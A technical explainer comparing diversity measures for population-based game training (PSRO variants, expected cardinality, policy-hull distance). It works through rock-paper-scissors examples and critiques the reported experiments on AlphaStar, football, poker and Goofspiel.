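The following table starts with rock, paper and scissors and adds one more strategy. The opponents are always the original three moves.

| Added strategy | Its payoff row | Squared distance from the triangle | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.50 |
| Second scissors | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.58 |
| Half rock, half paper | (½, −½, 0) | 0 | 1.53 |
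| X | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.48 | 1.82 |
| Loses every match | (−1, −1, −1) | 3 | 2.25 |
| Wins every match | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2.25 |

Distance handles copies better than expected cardinality does. A second scissors leaves the gamescape unchanged, so it scores zero on distance, but it raises one eigenvalue of the kernel from 3 to 5, which slightly raises expected cardinality. More copies of scissors could raise expected cardinality further, though never above 1.75.

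Both measures give the strategy that always loses a much higher score than X, which beats every move in the population. The losing strategy's row is at right angles to the triangle and longer than X's. Neither measure distinguishes a strategy that always loses from one that always wins, because squaring removes the sign. These scores reward new ways of losing as much as new ways of winning, so a trainer has to combine them with a reward for winning.

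Perez-Nieves and colleagues use RPS-X, the game in which the rectified response fails, as evidence for expected cardinality. They also add each new strategy to the set of opponents, which changes the scores. A copy of rock, paper or scissors then scores 1.67 and X scores 2.15, so choosing the highest score finds X. But the only alternatives to X in that game are copies. If the game also contained a player who always resigned, that player would score 3.0, and the rule would choose it over X.

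Their appendix describes a less extreme case, a randomly generated game with 150 strategies, 25 of them especially bad. When they replaced expected cardinality with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared payoffs), the norm kept selecting bad strategies because their rows were long vectors. They explain that expected cardinality would at worst select one of them, since the rest would then no longer be diverse. In the table above, the first player who always loses adds 0.75, and a second would add only 0.11. This protection is weaker when bad strategies lose to different opponents, because each one's row may then point in a new direction.

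### Adding a reward for winning

Perez-Nieves and colleagues train a new strategy to maximise its average result against the opponent's mixture plus a diversity weight, $\tau$, times the population's expected cardinality. Against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, X averages 0.4 and the player who always loses averages −1, so X leads by 1.4 before the diversity term is added. With the opponents fixed as in the table, the loser overtakes X only if $\tau$ is above about 3.3. If squared distance replaces expected cardinality, a weight of about 0.56 is enough. A weight that keeps X ahead under one measure can therefore put the loser ahead under another, and changing the payoff scale also changes which weights keep X ahead.

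Some of their programs combine the two goals differently. For games with a complete payoff table, the pseudocode chooses at random which goal to pursue. With the stated setting of 0.15, it moves the new strategy towards the most diverse choice 15 percent of the time, regardless of that choice's payoff, and towards the best response otherwise. If the table contained a strategy that resigns and that strategy gave the highest diversity score, the program would sometimes move towards it.

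Liu, Jia and colleagues reward distance by changing how much the learner practises against each opponent. For each opponent, they calculate how quickly the lower bound would rise if the learner's result against it improved, multiply that rate by the diversity weight, and add the opponent's equilibrium probability. The learner practises more at beating opponents with large positive totals, and practises losing to those with negative totals.

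In the full rock-paper-scissors triangle, for example, the lower bound is $(a_1+a_2+a_3)^2/3$, where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the new strategy's results against rock, paper and scissors. Improving any of these results increases the bound if their sum is positive, but decreases it if their sum is negative. With equilibrium probabilities of one third each and a diversity weight of 0.5, training would worsen a strategy's results against all three opponents if those results added up to less than −1.

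Liu, Jia and colleagues warn that a badly chosen starting point can push training towards worse results. To avoid this, they first train for winning, with a bonus for unusual behaviour, and add the distance bonus afterwards. In this example, a strategy that has learned a best response to the even mixture scores at least zero on average, so the distance bonus can no longer push it towards losing.

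### One family of measures

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several diversity scores follow the same recipe:

1. Describe each strategy by a list of numbers, such as its payoff row or its probability of taking each action.
2. Choose a function $K$ that measures the similarity of two lists, and fill in a kernel with the similarity of every pair.
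3. Find the kernel's eigenvalues, apply an increasing function $f$ to each and add up the results.

The unified diversity measure is therefore $\sum_i f(\lambda_i)$. Expected cardinality uses payoff rows, the dot product of two rows as $K$, and $f(x)=x/(1+x)$. Setting $f(x)=\ln x$ gives the logarithm of the determinant, which Parker-Holder and colleagues applied to behaviour in 2020. When applied to payoff rows, the determinant assigns no diversity to rock, paper and scissors, even with all three in the population, because one eigenvalue is zero.

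Liu, Yu and colleagues also present effective diversity as a special case, with $f(x)=x$. That claim is too strong, because their version squares the payoffs that the original adds up, and the two can rank populations differently. For example, a population of five strategies arranged in a circle, each beating the next two and losing to the other two, has an effective diversity of 0.4, higher than the 0.33 for rock-paper-scissors. Under the squared version, the same population scores 0.03, lower than the 0.07 for rock-paper-scissors.

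For $f$, Liu, Yu and colleagues recommend a function that starts at zero and levels off, so that adding a new direction counts for more than strengthening an old one. Their experiments use

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}-\frac12,\qquad K(x,y)=(x\cdot y+1)^3,$$

where $x\cdot y$ is the ordinary product of two payoff rows. They chose the cube after comparing several similarity functions on randomly generated games, where it gave the best results.

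These choices give rock, paper and scissors a score of 1.50 when the opponents are the three original moves. A second scissors adds practically nothing, which improves on expected cardinality. But a strategy that plays half rock and half paper adds 0.42, almost as much as X, which adds 0.46. Cubing the similarities makes a mixture look different from the moves it combines, although the mixture cannot produce any new results. The strategy that always loses adds 0.50, so this measure needs a reward for winning too.

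This example also weakens the paper's claim that maximising the measure enlarges the gamescape. The proof assumes that a strategy raises the score only if no combination of the old payoff rows can reproduce its own row, but the mixture of rock and paper raises the score even though its row can be reproduced. Perez-Nieves and colleagues also make the stronger claim that each new strategy their method adds strictly enlarges the gamescape. That cannot always be true. A population containing rock, paper and scissors already has the complete gamescape of that game, yet adding a copy of one of them still raises expected cardinality.

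### What the convergence proofs require

The papers prove convergence only for some of their algorithms and under conditions that differ from those of their main experiments.

Perez-Nieves and colleagues prove that fictitious play with the diversity bonus converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, provided the diversity weight shrinks to zero. They build on a 2006 theorem by Leslie and Collins, which allows approximate best responses as long as the errors vanish over time. A similar theorem holds for the unified measure, with the same condition on the weight.

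Part of the proof for expected cardinality is faulty. The conclusion that there is only one best choice at each step rests on the claim that the score is strictly concave, meaning that a blend of two options always scores more than the average of their scores. The score is concave in the entries of the kernel, but those entries depend on the squares of the payoffs. For example, if a population contains only rock and is tested against all three moves, adding either paper or scissors gives a score of 1.25, while adding an even mixture of the two gives 0.71. Paper and scissors are equally good choices, so the best choice is not unique.

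The convergence result still holds without that step. Expected cardinality is always below the rank of the payoff table, so the bonus cannot exceed the diversity weight times the rank. The chosen strategy therefore falls short of a true best response by at most that amount, which goes to zero as the weight does. With a constant weight of 0.15 in rock-paper-scissors, where the rank is 2, the shortfall could remain as large as 0.3.

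Perez-Nieves and colleagues also combine expected cardinality with α-Rank, an alternative to Nash equilibrium. α-Rank follows how players switch to better replies and finds the groups of strategies that this switching never leaves. They prove that the combined method reaches a cycle within such a group in two-player symmetric games. The proof assumes an exact search through every strategy, which is possible for a known payoff table but not for neural networks.

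Neither paper proves that PSRO with a diversity bonus, the version most relevant to large games, converges to a Nash equilibrium. In a finite game, a developer can restore double oracle's guarantee by adding an exact best response, computed without the bonus, in every round and stopping only when no best response would increase either player's payoff. The developer can also add diverse strategies, which take computing time but cannot prevent convergence.

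### The AlphaStar payoff table

The main experiment by Perez-Nieves and colleagues uses a payoff table for 888 StarCraft II agents from the training of AlphaStar, which Czarnecki and colleagues had analysed in their work on spinning tops. The algorithms treat the agents as moves in a very large rock-paper-scissors game and look up each result in the table instead of playing StarCraft, so a researcher can calculate exact best responses and exploitability.

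The diverse version of PSRO reached the lowest exploitability with fewer than 50 strategies, and its exploitability kept approaching zero as the population grew. The other methods, including self-play, plain PSRO and the rectified response, levelled off at higher values. Perez-Nieves and colleagues believe those methods kept rediscovering strategies they already had. Each member of the population was a mixture of agents, so 50 members may draw on more than 50 of the original 888 agents.

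In the same test on payoff tables from 27 other games, Diverse PSRO did at least as well as the other versions of PSRO every time. Its exploitability came close to zero in almost all 28 games. This is good evidence that the bonus helps in choosing among known strategies. It doesn't guarantee a robust StarCraft player, because an agent outside the table might still beat the whole population. The experiments used a constant diversity setting of 0.15, so the theorem about a vanishing weight doesn't explain their success.

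Liu, Yu and colleagues later used the AlphaStar table to compare diversity measures, and their own measure gave the lowest exploitability. It also gave the highest diversity, but they measured diversity with the formula their algorithm maximised. On a table of 1,679 AlphaGo strategies, their method was competitive with most of the others.

These comparisons take less computation with a complete table than they would in a real game. The program scores a possible new strategy by looking up its results, whereas a developer training neural networks would have to play it against every stored opponent. Even with the table, Perez-Nieves and colleagues estimate that calculating diversity multiplies the work per round by roughly the number of strategies in the population. Liu, Jia and colleagues left expected cardinality out of their simulated football experiments because it required an evolutionary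 search that they considered impractical at that scale.

### Seven humps and Colonel Blotto

A finite table cannot test whether a method discovers new strategies, so Perez-Nieves and colleagues also used a game with infinitely many. Seven humps are evenly spaced around a circle on a plane, and each strategy is a point on the plane. The closer the point is to a hump's centre, the more weight the strategy puts on that hump. Each hump beats three others and loses to the remaining three, as in an enlarged rock-paper-scissors. The payoff also has a transitive part, which rewards a higher total weight and so favours points near a hump's centre. A strong population has to find all seven humps and place strategies close to their centres.

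The strategies start near the middle of the circle and improve by gradient ascent on their payoff. Plain PSRO and the rectified response failed to cover all the humps, while Perez-Nieves and colleagues report that diverse PSRO covered them almost perfectly and reached zero exploitability. Its diversity weight rose from almost zero to about 0.7 over 50 rounds, although the convergence theorem for fictitious play requires this weight to fall.

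Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the seven-hump game again and published the numbers, with exploitability summed over the two players.

| Method | Diversity bonus | Exploitability (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PSRO | None | 0.337 ± 0.004 |
| Rectified response | Only through its choice of opponents | 0.351 ± 0.002 |
| Pipeline PSRO | None | 0.023 ± 0.004 |
| PSRO with expected cardinality | Yes | 0.021 ± 0.004 |
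| PSRO with the determinant of payoff rows | Yes | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
| PSRO with the unified measure | Yes | 0.021 ± 0.004 |

Pipeline PSRO, which trains several new strategies in parallel, did almost as well as the methods with a diversity bonus, so the bonus is not necessary for solving this game. Comparing diverse PSRO only with plain PSRO makes the bonus look more important than it is. The differences among the last four methods are smaller than the reported uncertainty.

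Liu, Yu and colleagues rely more on another test, in which they train an opponent to exploit the population while the population mixes its strategies as well as it can. Against the strongest test opponent, the population from the unified measure averaged 0.018, compared with 0.011 for pipeline PSRO. But because the game is symmetric, an ideal opponent could hold any population to zero or less. The positive scores show that the test opponents had not found the best replies, so the small advantage is hard to interpret.

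A version with nine humps gave a similar result for distance to the gamescape. Liu, Jia and colleagues report a summed exploitability of 0.132 for pipeline PSRO alone and 0.138 with the distance bonus, a difference that is again within the uncertainty. In a separate test, raising the weight of the distance bonus from 1 to 50 increased exploitability from 0.14 to 0.31.

In the 10-coin version of Colonel Blotto, Perez-Nieves and colleagues matched diverse PSRO against plain PSRO and the rectified response. Over ten runs, the diverse player was consistently less exploitable than its opponent. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that, in the same game, the unified measure performed about as well as the other diversity bonuses and better than the methods without one. Whether a method rewarded different results therefore mattered more in these experiments than which formula it used to do so.

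## Measuring differences in behaviour

Response measures compare strategies only by their scores, not by how they play. Suppose two strategies in a race through a maze take routes of equal length that share no moves after the entrance. Both get the same results against every opponent in the payoff table, so a response measure cannot distinguish them. The difference could still matter later, because a new opponent might block one of the routes.

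Small changes in play can also have large effects. In a maze example from Liu, Jia and colleagues, two strategies make the same choice at nine junctions and differ at the tenth. Their choices are 90 percent the same, but one strategy can reach the exit while the other runs into a dead end. Liu and colleagues therefore measure differences in results and behaviour separately and reward both.

Papers use the word "behavioural" in different ways. Perez-Nieves and colleagues apply it to expected cardinality, reasoning that strategies with different characteristics should get different results. Here, it refers only to differences in what strategies do, such as which units StarCraft agents built in the experiment by Garnelo and colleagues.

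A simple behavioural measure, which Liu and colleagues credit to McKee and colleagues, compares two strategies' action probabilities in a sample of game states. It halves the sum of the absolute differences in each state, then averages the results over the states. The two maze strategies that differ at one junction in ten score 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the score depends on which states the experimenter samples, and a difference in a common state should presumably count for more than one in a rare state.

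### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure solves the sampling problem by recording how often play produces each combination of state and action:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $P(s_t=s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at move $t$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ there. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later moves count a little less. Without discounting, the measure is each state-action pair's share of all moves. Liu and colleagues include the opponent's actions in $a$, so the measure describes a match between two particular players.

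Suppose a football attack consists of two moves. A player in midfield passes the ball to the left or right winger, who always crosses it. Strategy A passes left 80 percent of the time, and strategy B passes right 80 percent of the time.

| State and action | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Midfield, pass left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Midfield, pass right | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Left wing, cross | 0.4 | 0.1 |
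| Right wing, cross | 0.1 | 0.4 |

To compare two columns like these, Liu and colleagues use an $f$-divergence. This is a family of measures of the form $\sum_x Q(x)\,f\big(P(x)/Q(x)\big)$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(x)=x\ln x$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For strategies A and B, it is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 ≈ 0.83. Identical columns would give zero.

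Liu and colleagues prove that in a game with only one move, the divergence between occupancy measures is simply the divergence between the two strategies' action probabilities. The opponent's choices have the same distribution in both cases, so they cancel. This makes it easy to revisit the example from Perez-Nieves and colleagues of two players who choose rock 99 and 98 percent of the time and scissors otherwise:

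$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.98}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.02}\approx 0.0101-0.0069\approx 0.003.$$

A player who chooses rock and scissors equally often has a divergence of 1.27 from the 98 percent player, about 400 times the 0.003 calculated above. The order of the two strategies matters, since swapping them in that earlier calculation gives 0.004. KL divergence becomes infinite if the new strategy takes an action that the old one never takes. Neural networks usually avoid this because they give every action at least a tiny probability, but anyone comparing hand-written strategies has to add small probabilities to the unused actions first.

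When PSRO trains a new strategy, Liu and colleagues measure how differently it and the player's current equilibrium mixture would play against the opponent's equilibrium mixture. Yao and colleagues object that this compares the new strategy with one mixture, not with the whole population. For example, if the population contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play only paper. A second copy of rock then seems as new as scissors, because the mixture uses neither.

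### A reward for unfamiliar play

Nobody can list every state of a large game, so Liu and colleagues replace the exact divergence with a bonus that a reinforcement learning program can collect during play. They adapt the idea from random expert distillation, a method for training a program to imitate an expert:

1. Draw one strategy from each player's equilibrium mixture, have the two play, and record the states and actions. Repeat this for many pairs.
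2. Create a neural network with random weights that never change. It gives an arbitrary output for every state and action.
3. Train another network to reproduce those outputs on the recorded states and actions.
4. While training a new strategy, add a bonus at every move in proportion to the gap between the two networks' outputs.

The trained network predicts familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the bonus draws the new strategy towards play that the current mixture rarely produces. Liu and colleagues considered training a classifier to distinguish new play from old, but it would need retraining every time the new strategy changed, whereas the prediction networks stay fixed for the whole round.

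The bonus only roughly approximates the divergence. In the football example, strategy A produces all four combinations at least some of the time, so a well-trained network would predict all of them accurately. Strategy B would then receive almost no bonus, even though its divergence from A is 0.83. The bonus detects entirely new actions and states better than it detects changes in how often familiar ones occur.

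The nine-hump game has only one move, so Liu and colleagues could use the exact divergence. They added different bonuses to pipeline PSRO. The last column of the table below gives the average result of the population's best mix of strategies against the strongest test opponent.

| Bonus | Exploitability | Result against the strongest test opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | −0.125 |
| Behaviour only | 0.411 | −0.126 |
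| Response only | 0.138 | −0.124 |
| Both | 0.133 | −0.122 |

With the behavioural bonus alone, the mixture that PSRO produced became about three times as exploitable, although the strategies were almost as useful to a player who mixed them well. It is not certain which bonus caused this, because one set of labels may be swapped. The appendix lists weights of 1 for behaviour and 1,500 for response in this game, but the tables that vary one weight at a time test behaviour from 7.5 to 7,500 and response from 0.5 to 50, so it is worth checking the code before relying on the 0.411.

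### The football experiment

Liu and colleagues' largest test used Google Research Football, which simulates full 11-a-side matches. A match lasts 3,000 steps, and the learner chooses among 19 actions, such as moving, passing and stealing the ball. Goals are rare, so the learner also received a reward of 0.1 the first time its team had the ball in each of several regions of the pitch.

The researchers compared self-play, plain PSRO, the rectified response, and PSRO with a behavioural bonus, a response bonus or both. Each method trained for 300,000 steps and saved a strategy whenever the win rate against the current opponent changed by less than five percentage points between two checks, or after 50,000 steps at most. Both diversity weights were 0.5.

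PSRO with both bonuses had the largest average goal difference against the simulation's built-in opponents, which the researchers set to several levels of difficulty. It also reached the highest Elo rating, about 1,300, and beat each of the other methods in direct matches:

| Opponent | Win rate of PSRO with both bonuses |
|---|---|
| Rectified response | 80% |
| Plain PSRO | 78% |
| Self-play | 74% |
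| PSRO with the behavioural bonus | 69% |
| PSRO with the response bonus | 57% |

These win rates average about 72 percent, although the paper's main text gives 60 percent. The last two rows suggest that both bonuses helped, but that the response bonus contributed more. The strategy produced with both bonuses won 69 percent of its matches against the version with only the behavioural bonus, and 57 percent against the version with only the response bonus. When the two single-bonus versions met, the response version won 54 percent.

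The game is too large to measure exploitability reliably. Beating five related methods and a set of built-in opponents is weaker evidence, since a specially trained opponent might still find a weakness. The comparison also left out two of the strongest competitors. Expected cardinality was too slow for football, and the researchers omitted pipeline PSRO to simplify the programming. They state that omitting it does not affect the ranking of the methods, but in the nine-hump game pipeline PSRO without a bonus did as well as any version with one.

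In the published version of *Towards Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, the researchers acknowledge that they tuned the diversity weights by hand and that the rule for when to stop training each strategy could be improved.

### Mixing strategies instead of results

The policy hull is the set of all mixtures of a population's strategies. Unlike the gamescape, it does not depend on the opponents in the payoff table. Yao and colleagues aim to enlarge the hull, because doing so can never make a population more exploitable.

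To measure differences in behaviour, researchers need to describe each strategy by a list of numbers with two properties. Different strategies must have different lists, and the list for a mixture of strategies must be the weighted average of its members' lists. Payoff rows have the second property but not the first, because different strategies can earn the same payoffs.

Action probabilities lack the second property in games with more than one move. Consider two poker strategies. The bold one bets in both rounds. The timid one bets in the first round only 10 percent of the time, and after doing so it always checks in the second. A player tosses a coin before the game to decide which strategy to use. If the player bets in the first round, there is a 91 percent chance that they are using the bold strategy and will bet again. Averaging the two strategies' second-round probabilities would give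 50 percent.

The sequence form avoids this mistake. For each state and action, it multiplies the probabilities of all the player's own choices that lead there:

$$x(s,a)=\prod_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)\,\text{on the path to}\,(s,a)}\pi(\tilde a\mid\tilde s).$$

The path includes the action $a$ itself and leaves out the choices of the opponent and the deck. There is only one such path if players remember everything they have seen and done. These are the sequence forms of the two poker strategies:

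| The player's own actions | Bold | Timid | Coin toss between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Bet, then bet | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bet, then check | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Check | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Each number in the last column is the average of the two before it. Dividing 0.50 by 0.55 gives the 91 percent chance of a further bet.

Occupancy measures also have both properties, according to Yao and colleagues, but they depend on the opponent and on the rules that move the game from one state to the next. Neither the sequence form nor an occupancy measure uniquely identifies a strategy, because neither records what the strategy would do in states it never reaches. This is harmless for the sequence form, which omits only states that the player's own choices rule out. An occupancy measure also omits states that the current opponent never allows but a different opponent might.

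### Distance from the policy hull

To compare two sequence forms, Yao and colleagues use a Bregman divergence. This is the gap between the value of a convex function at one point and the value predicted by a straight-line approximation from another point. With a suitable convex function, built from the entropy of the player's choices in each state, the divergence becomes a weighted sum of KL divergences:

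$$\text{dist}(\pi,\pi')=\sum_s r_\pi(s)\,\beta_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big).$$

Here $r_\pi(s)$ is the probability that the new strategy's own choices lead to state $s$, and $\beta_s$ is a weight that the designer can choose. Yao and colleagues set it to the probability that an opponent $b$ makes the choices that lead to $s$. The two probabilities together determine how often the state occurs when the new strategy plays against $b$, so the distance reduces to an average that a program can estimate by playing:

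$$\text{dist}(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,b}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big)\big].$$

The program plays the new strategy against $b$, calculates the KL divergence in each state it visits, and takes the average. This avoids building the sequence form, which would be far too long in a large game. The new strategy's distance from the hull is its distance from the nearest mixture in the hull.

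The table below uses rock-paper-scissors to show how this differs from the other measures. The population consists of rock, paper and scissors, and the game has three more moves: X, a move that always loses, and a move that has the same results as scissors. To keep the KL divergences finite, every strategy plays its main move 95 percent of the time and each of the other five moves 1 percent of the time. The gamescape column is calculated as if every strategy always played its main move.

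| New strategy | Squared distance from the gamescape | KL divergence from the equilibrium mixture | Distance from the policy hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of rock | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Half rock, half paper | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Duplicate of scissors | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| X | 0.48 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Always loses | 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A copy or a mixture of existing strategies scores zero on the policy hull measure but above zero on Liu and colleagues' behavioural measure. Both behavioural measures score the duplicate as highly as X, because neither takes into account whether the new move achieves anything new.

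Behavioural distance avoids one fault of the response measures, which favour the strategy that always loses over X. Here it gives the two the same bonus because the population uses both moves equally rarely, so X is preferred for its better results whatever the diversity weight. If the population already used X more often than the losing move, the losing move would get the larger bonus.

Distance from the hull also rewards a player for strengthening a weak strategy, whereas the lower bound that Liu and colleagues use for response diversity does not always do so. Suppose the stored versions of rock, paper and scissors play their main move half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. No mixture of them plays rock more than half the time, so pure rock is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from the hull.

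### The training algorithm

Yao and colleagues call their method policy space diversity PSRO, or PSD-PSRO. A new strategy $\pi$ maximises

$$u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,b}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,h(s)\big)\big],$$

where $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is its average result against the opponent's equilibrium mixture $\sigma$, $\lambda$ is the diversity weight and $H$ is the policy hull. The method keeps the usual PSRO loop and changes only how each player trains a new strategy:

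1. Make a copy of the newest strategy to train, and draw $K$ mixtures at random from the policy hull.
2. Play the copy against opponents drawn from $\sigma$, recording the states, actions and final results.
3. Find the sampled mixture whose play is closest to the copy's on average, and use the KL divergence from it as a bonus.
4. Adjust the copy to increase its result and its bonus. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many games.

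The adjustment in step 4 has three parts. It makes actions that led to good results more likely, makes actions that led to states with a large bonus more likely, and moves the action probabilities in the visited states further from those of the nearest mixture. Without the last part, the learner could find unusual behaviour only by trial and error, even though the program can calculate directly which changes increase the divergence.

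Yao and colleagues prove that, if the method solves the objective exactly, it can stop only at an equilibrium of the full game. Until the equilibrium of the payoff table is also an equilibrium of the full game, at least one player has a best response that scores higher than any mixture in that player's hull. This best response is also a positive distance from the hull, while every mixture inside has a distance of zero. It therefore beats all of them on the combined objective, and the method must choose a strategy outside the hull. The proof does not bound how long the process takes, and it does not strictly apply to the practical version, which trains neural networks approximately.

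### What the practical version gives up

Finding the nearest mixture exactly would mean solving an optimisation problem over the whole hull. PSD-PSRO checks only the $K$ sampled mixtures, so it can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the half-rock, half-paper strategy is already in the hull, so its true distance is zero. If the sample contains only the three stored strategies, the measured distance is 1.5 and the strategy receives a bonus it should not get. If the sample also contains a mixture of 60 percent rock and 40 percent paper, the error falls to 0.02.

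Sampling becomes harder as the population grows. If a program draws mixtures of 50 strategies uniformly from all possible weights, the chance that some strategy gets more than half the weight is about one in eleven trillion. Even an exact copy of a stored strategy would look new. A developer can prevent this by always including the stored strategies themselves in the sample.

The choice of $b$ brings back some of the dependence on opponents that the sequence form was meant to remove. The derivation requires an opponent that takes every action with positive probability, so that every state the player can reach counts. Yao and colleagues instead use the opponent's current equilibrium mixture, because the program can then estimate the result and the distance from the same games. If the current poker opponents never raise, two strategies that differ only in how they answer a raise have a distance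 of zero, although the next opponent might raise every time. Yao and colleagues also mention a uniformly random opponent, which would reach more states but require extra games, many of them in situations that competent players avoid.

The diversity calculation adds little to the running time. In Leduc poker, it took 7.9 percent of the total, compared with 59.9 percent for training responses and 31.3 percent for filling in the payoff table.

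### Leduc poker and Goofspiel

Leduc poker is small enough for researchers to compute exploitability exactly. Yao and colleagues trained each response for 20,000 games, and PSD-PSRO reached lower exploitability than plain PSRO, the rectified response and pipeline PSRO. In a separate test with three runs per setting, exploitability fell from 0.590 without the bonus to 0.403 with a weight of 0.1, the weight used in the main comparison. Only the weight changed in this test, so it is the clearest evidence that the bonus itself helped, though too large a weight cancelled the benefit.

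In Goofspiel, each player has a hand of numbered cards, and prize cards are revealed one at a time. Both players secretly choose a card to bid, and the higher bid wins the prize's value in points. If the bids tie, nobody wins the prize. Every predictable strategy has a simple counter. With five cards, for example, a player who always bids the prize's value loses to an opponent who bids 1 on the prize worth 5 and one more than the prize's value on the rest. The opponent wins the other four prizes, for a score of 10 to 5.

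PSD-PSRO also had the lowest exploitability in the five-card version. The eight-card version was too large to calculate exploitability during training, so Yao and colleagues played the final mixtures against each other and averaged over five runs:

| | Against plain PSRO | Against the rectified response | Against pipeline PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PSD-PSRO** | 57.8% | 64.2% | 63.0% |
| **Pipeline PSRO** | 53.1% | 58.8% | – |

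PSD-PSRO won about 62 percent of its games on average. It did better against pipeline PSRO than against plain PSRO, even though pipeline PSRO beat plain PSRO. The winning margins therefore do not follow a single scale of strength, and the average could be quite different against other opponents.

The comparisons in poker and Goofspiel omit the two methods most similar to PSD-PSRO, because expected cardinality was again too difficult to combine with reinforcement learning and Liu and colleagues' code for complex games was not available. PSD-PSRO reached lower exploitability than both in the AlphaStar payoff table, but that is a one-move game among known agents. In 2024, *Fusion-PSRO* left out the same two methods in Leduc poker for the same reasons. These experiments therefore show that distance from the policy hull works better in sequential games than no bonus or the rectified response,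 but not that it works better than the earlier diversity bonuses.

Later researchers have used PSD-PSRO as a baseline, with mixed results. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, it was the best of the existing methods in Leduc poker and three-player Goofspiel. In two-player Goofspiel, the best existing method was Anytime PSRO, which has no diversity bonus and trains against the population's least exploitable mixture.

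*Conflux-PSRO* (2024) tested whether PSD-PSRO trained its responses well enough. The researchers took populations that PSD-PSRO had produced and trained the next strategy with their own method from the same starting point. In Goofspiel, where the highest possible score is 1, the new strategies scored 0.2 more on average than PSD-PSRO's. Some of that gap may come from the diversity bonus, which rewards unusual play even when it lowers the score. But a gap this large also suggests that training each response better could reduce exploitability further without changing how PSD-PSRO measures diversity.

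## Whether more diversity makes a population harder to beat

PSD-PSRO and the other methods with a diversity bonus reward a new strategy for being different, on the assumption that a varied population is harder to beat. Testing that assumption requires a measure of strength that does not depend on diversity. Exploitability alone is not enough, because it measures only one pair of mixtures, and a strong population can look weak if the players mix its strategies badly.

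### The best mixture a population allows

Yao and colleagues define population exploitability as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of a population's strategies can reach. Write $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the two players' policy hulls and $u$ for player 1's payoff. Then

$$\mathcal{PE}=\tfrac12\Big[\min_{q\in H_2}\max_{p'}u(p',q)-\max_{p\in H_1}\min_{q'}u(p,q')\Big],$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ range over every strategy in the full game. It is zero exactly when the hulls contain an equilibrium of that game.

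The last term, $\max_{p\in H_1}\min_{q'}u(p,q')$, is the payoff that player 1's population can guarantee against any opponent. Liu and colleagues had already proposed this measure and called it population effectivity. Papers abbreviate both it and population exploitability as PE, although a strong population has low population exploitability and high population effectivity. In a symmetric game with one shared population, each measure is the negative of the other.

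Liu and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show that ordinary exploitability can miss differences between populations. Player 1 has all three moves and player 2 has only rock. In the equilibrium of their payoff table, player 1 always plays paper. The best reply to rock scores 1, and so does scissors, the best reply to paper. The exploitability is therefore 1, and both players contribute equally to it, even though player 1's population is complete. Population effectivity distinguishes the two populations, because player 1 can guarantee 0 by mixing its moves evenly, while player 2 can guarantee only −1. The pair's population exploitability is ½, all of it due to player 2.

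Exploitability can also rise when a population improves. Suppose both players share a population whose only member plays rock half the time and scissors half the time, and training then adds pure rock:

| Population | Equilibrium of its table | Exploitability of that equilibrium | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rock, half scissors | The only member | ½ | ½ |
| With rock added | Rock always | 1 | ⅓ |

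Rock beats the original member, so the equilibrium uses only rock, which always loses to paper. A better mixture would play rock two thirds of the time in total. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues add scissors instead of rock, but this does not produce the effect. The original member beats scissors, so the equilibrium stays the same.

Enlarging the hull cannot raise population exploitability, because the larger hull still contains every mixture in the smaller one. But calculating population exploitability requires opponents from the full game, whereas calculating the equilibrium of a payoff table requires only the known strategies.

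### A larger gamescape and no gain in strength

Yao and colleagues use this measure to prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stronger population. In their example, player 2 has the ordinary rock-paper-scissors moves, R, P and S. Player 1 has the same moves plus an upgraded version of each (R′, P′ and S′), which beats the ordinary version instead of tying with it.

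Player 1's population is S, R′ and P′, and the candidates for the next addition are S′ and a strategy that plays R and R′ half the time each. These are player 1's payoffs:

| Player 1's strategy | Against R | Against P | Against S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| R′ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| P′ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate S′ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate half R, half R′ | ½ | −1 | 1 |

Player 2's population contains R, P and an even mixture of the two, but not S. Against those three opponents, S′ has the payoff row (−1, 1, 0), the same as S, so adding it leaves the gamescape unchanged. The other candidate has the row (½, −1, −¼). Its payoffs against R and P add up to −½, while those of any mixture of S, R′ and P′ add up to at least zero, so its row is outside the gamescape. A method that rewards gamescape growth would rank this candidate above S′.

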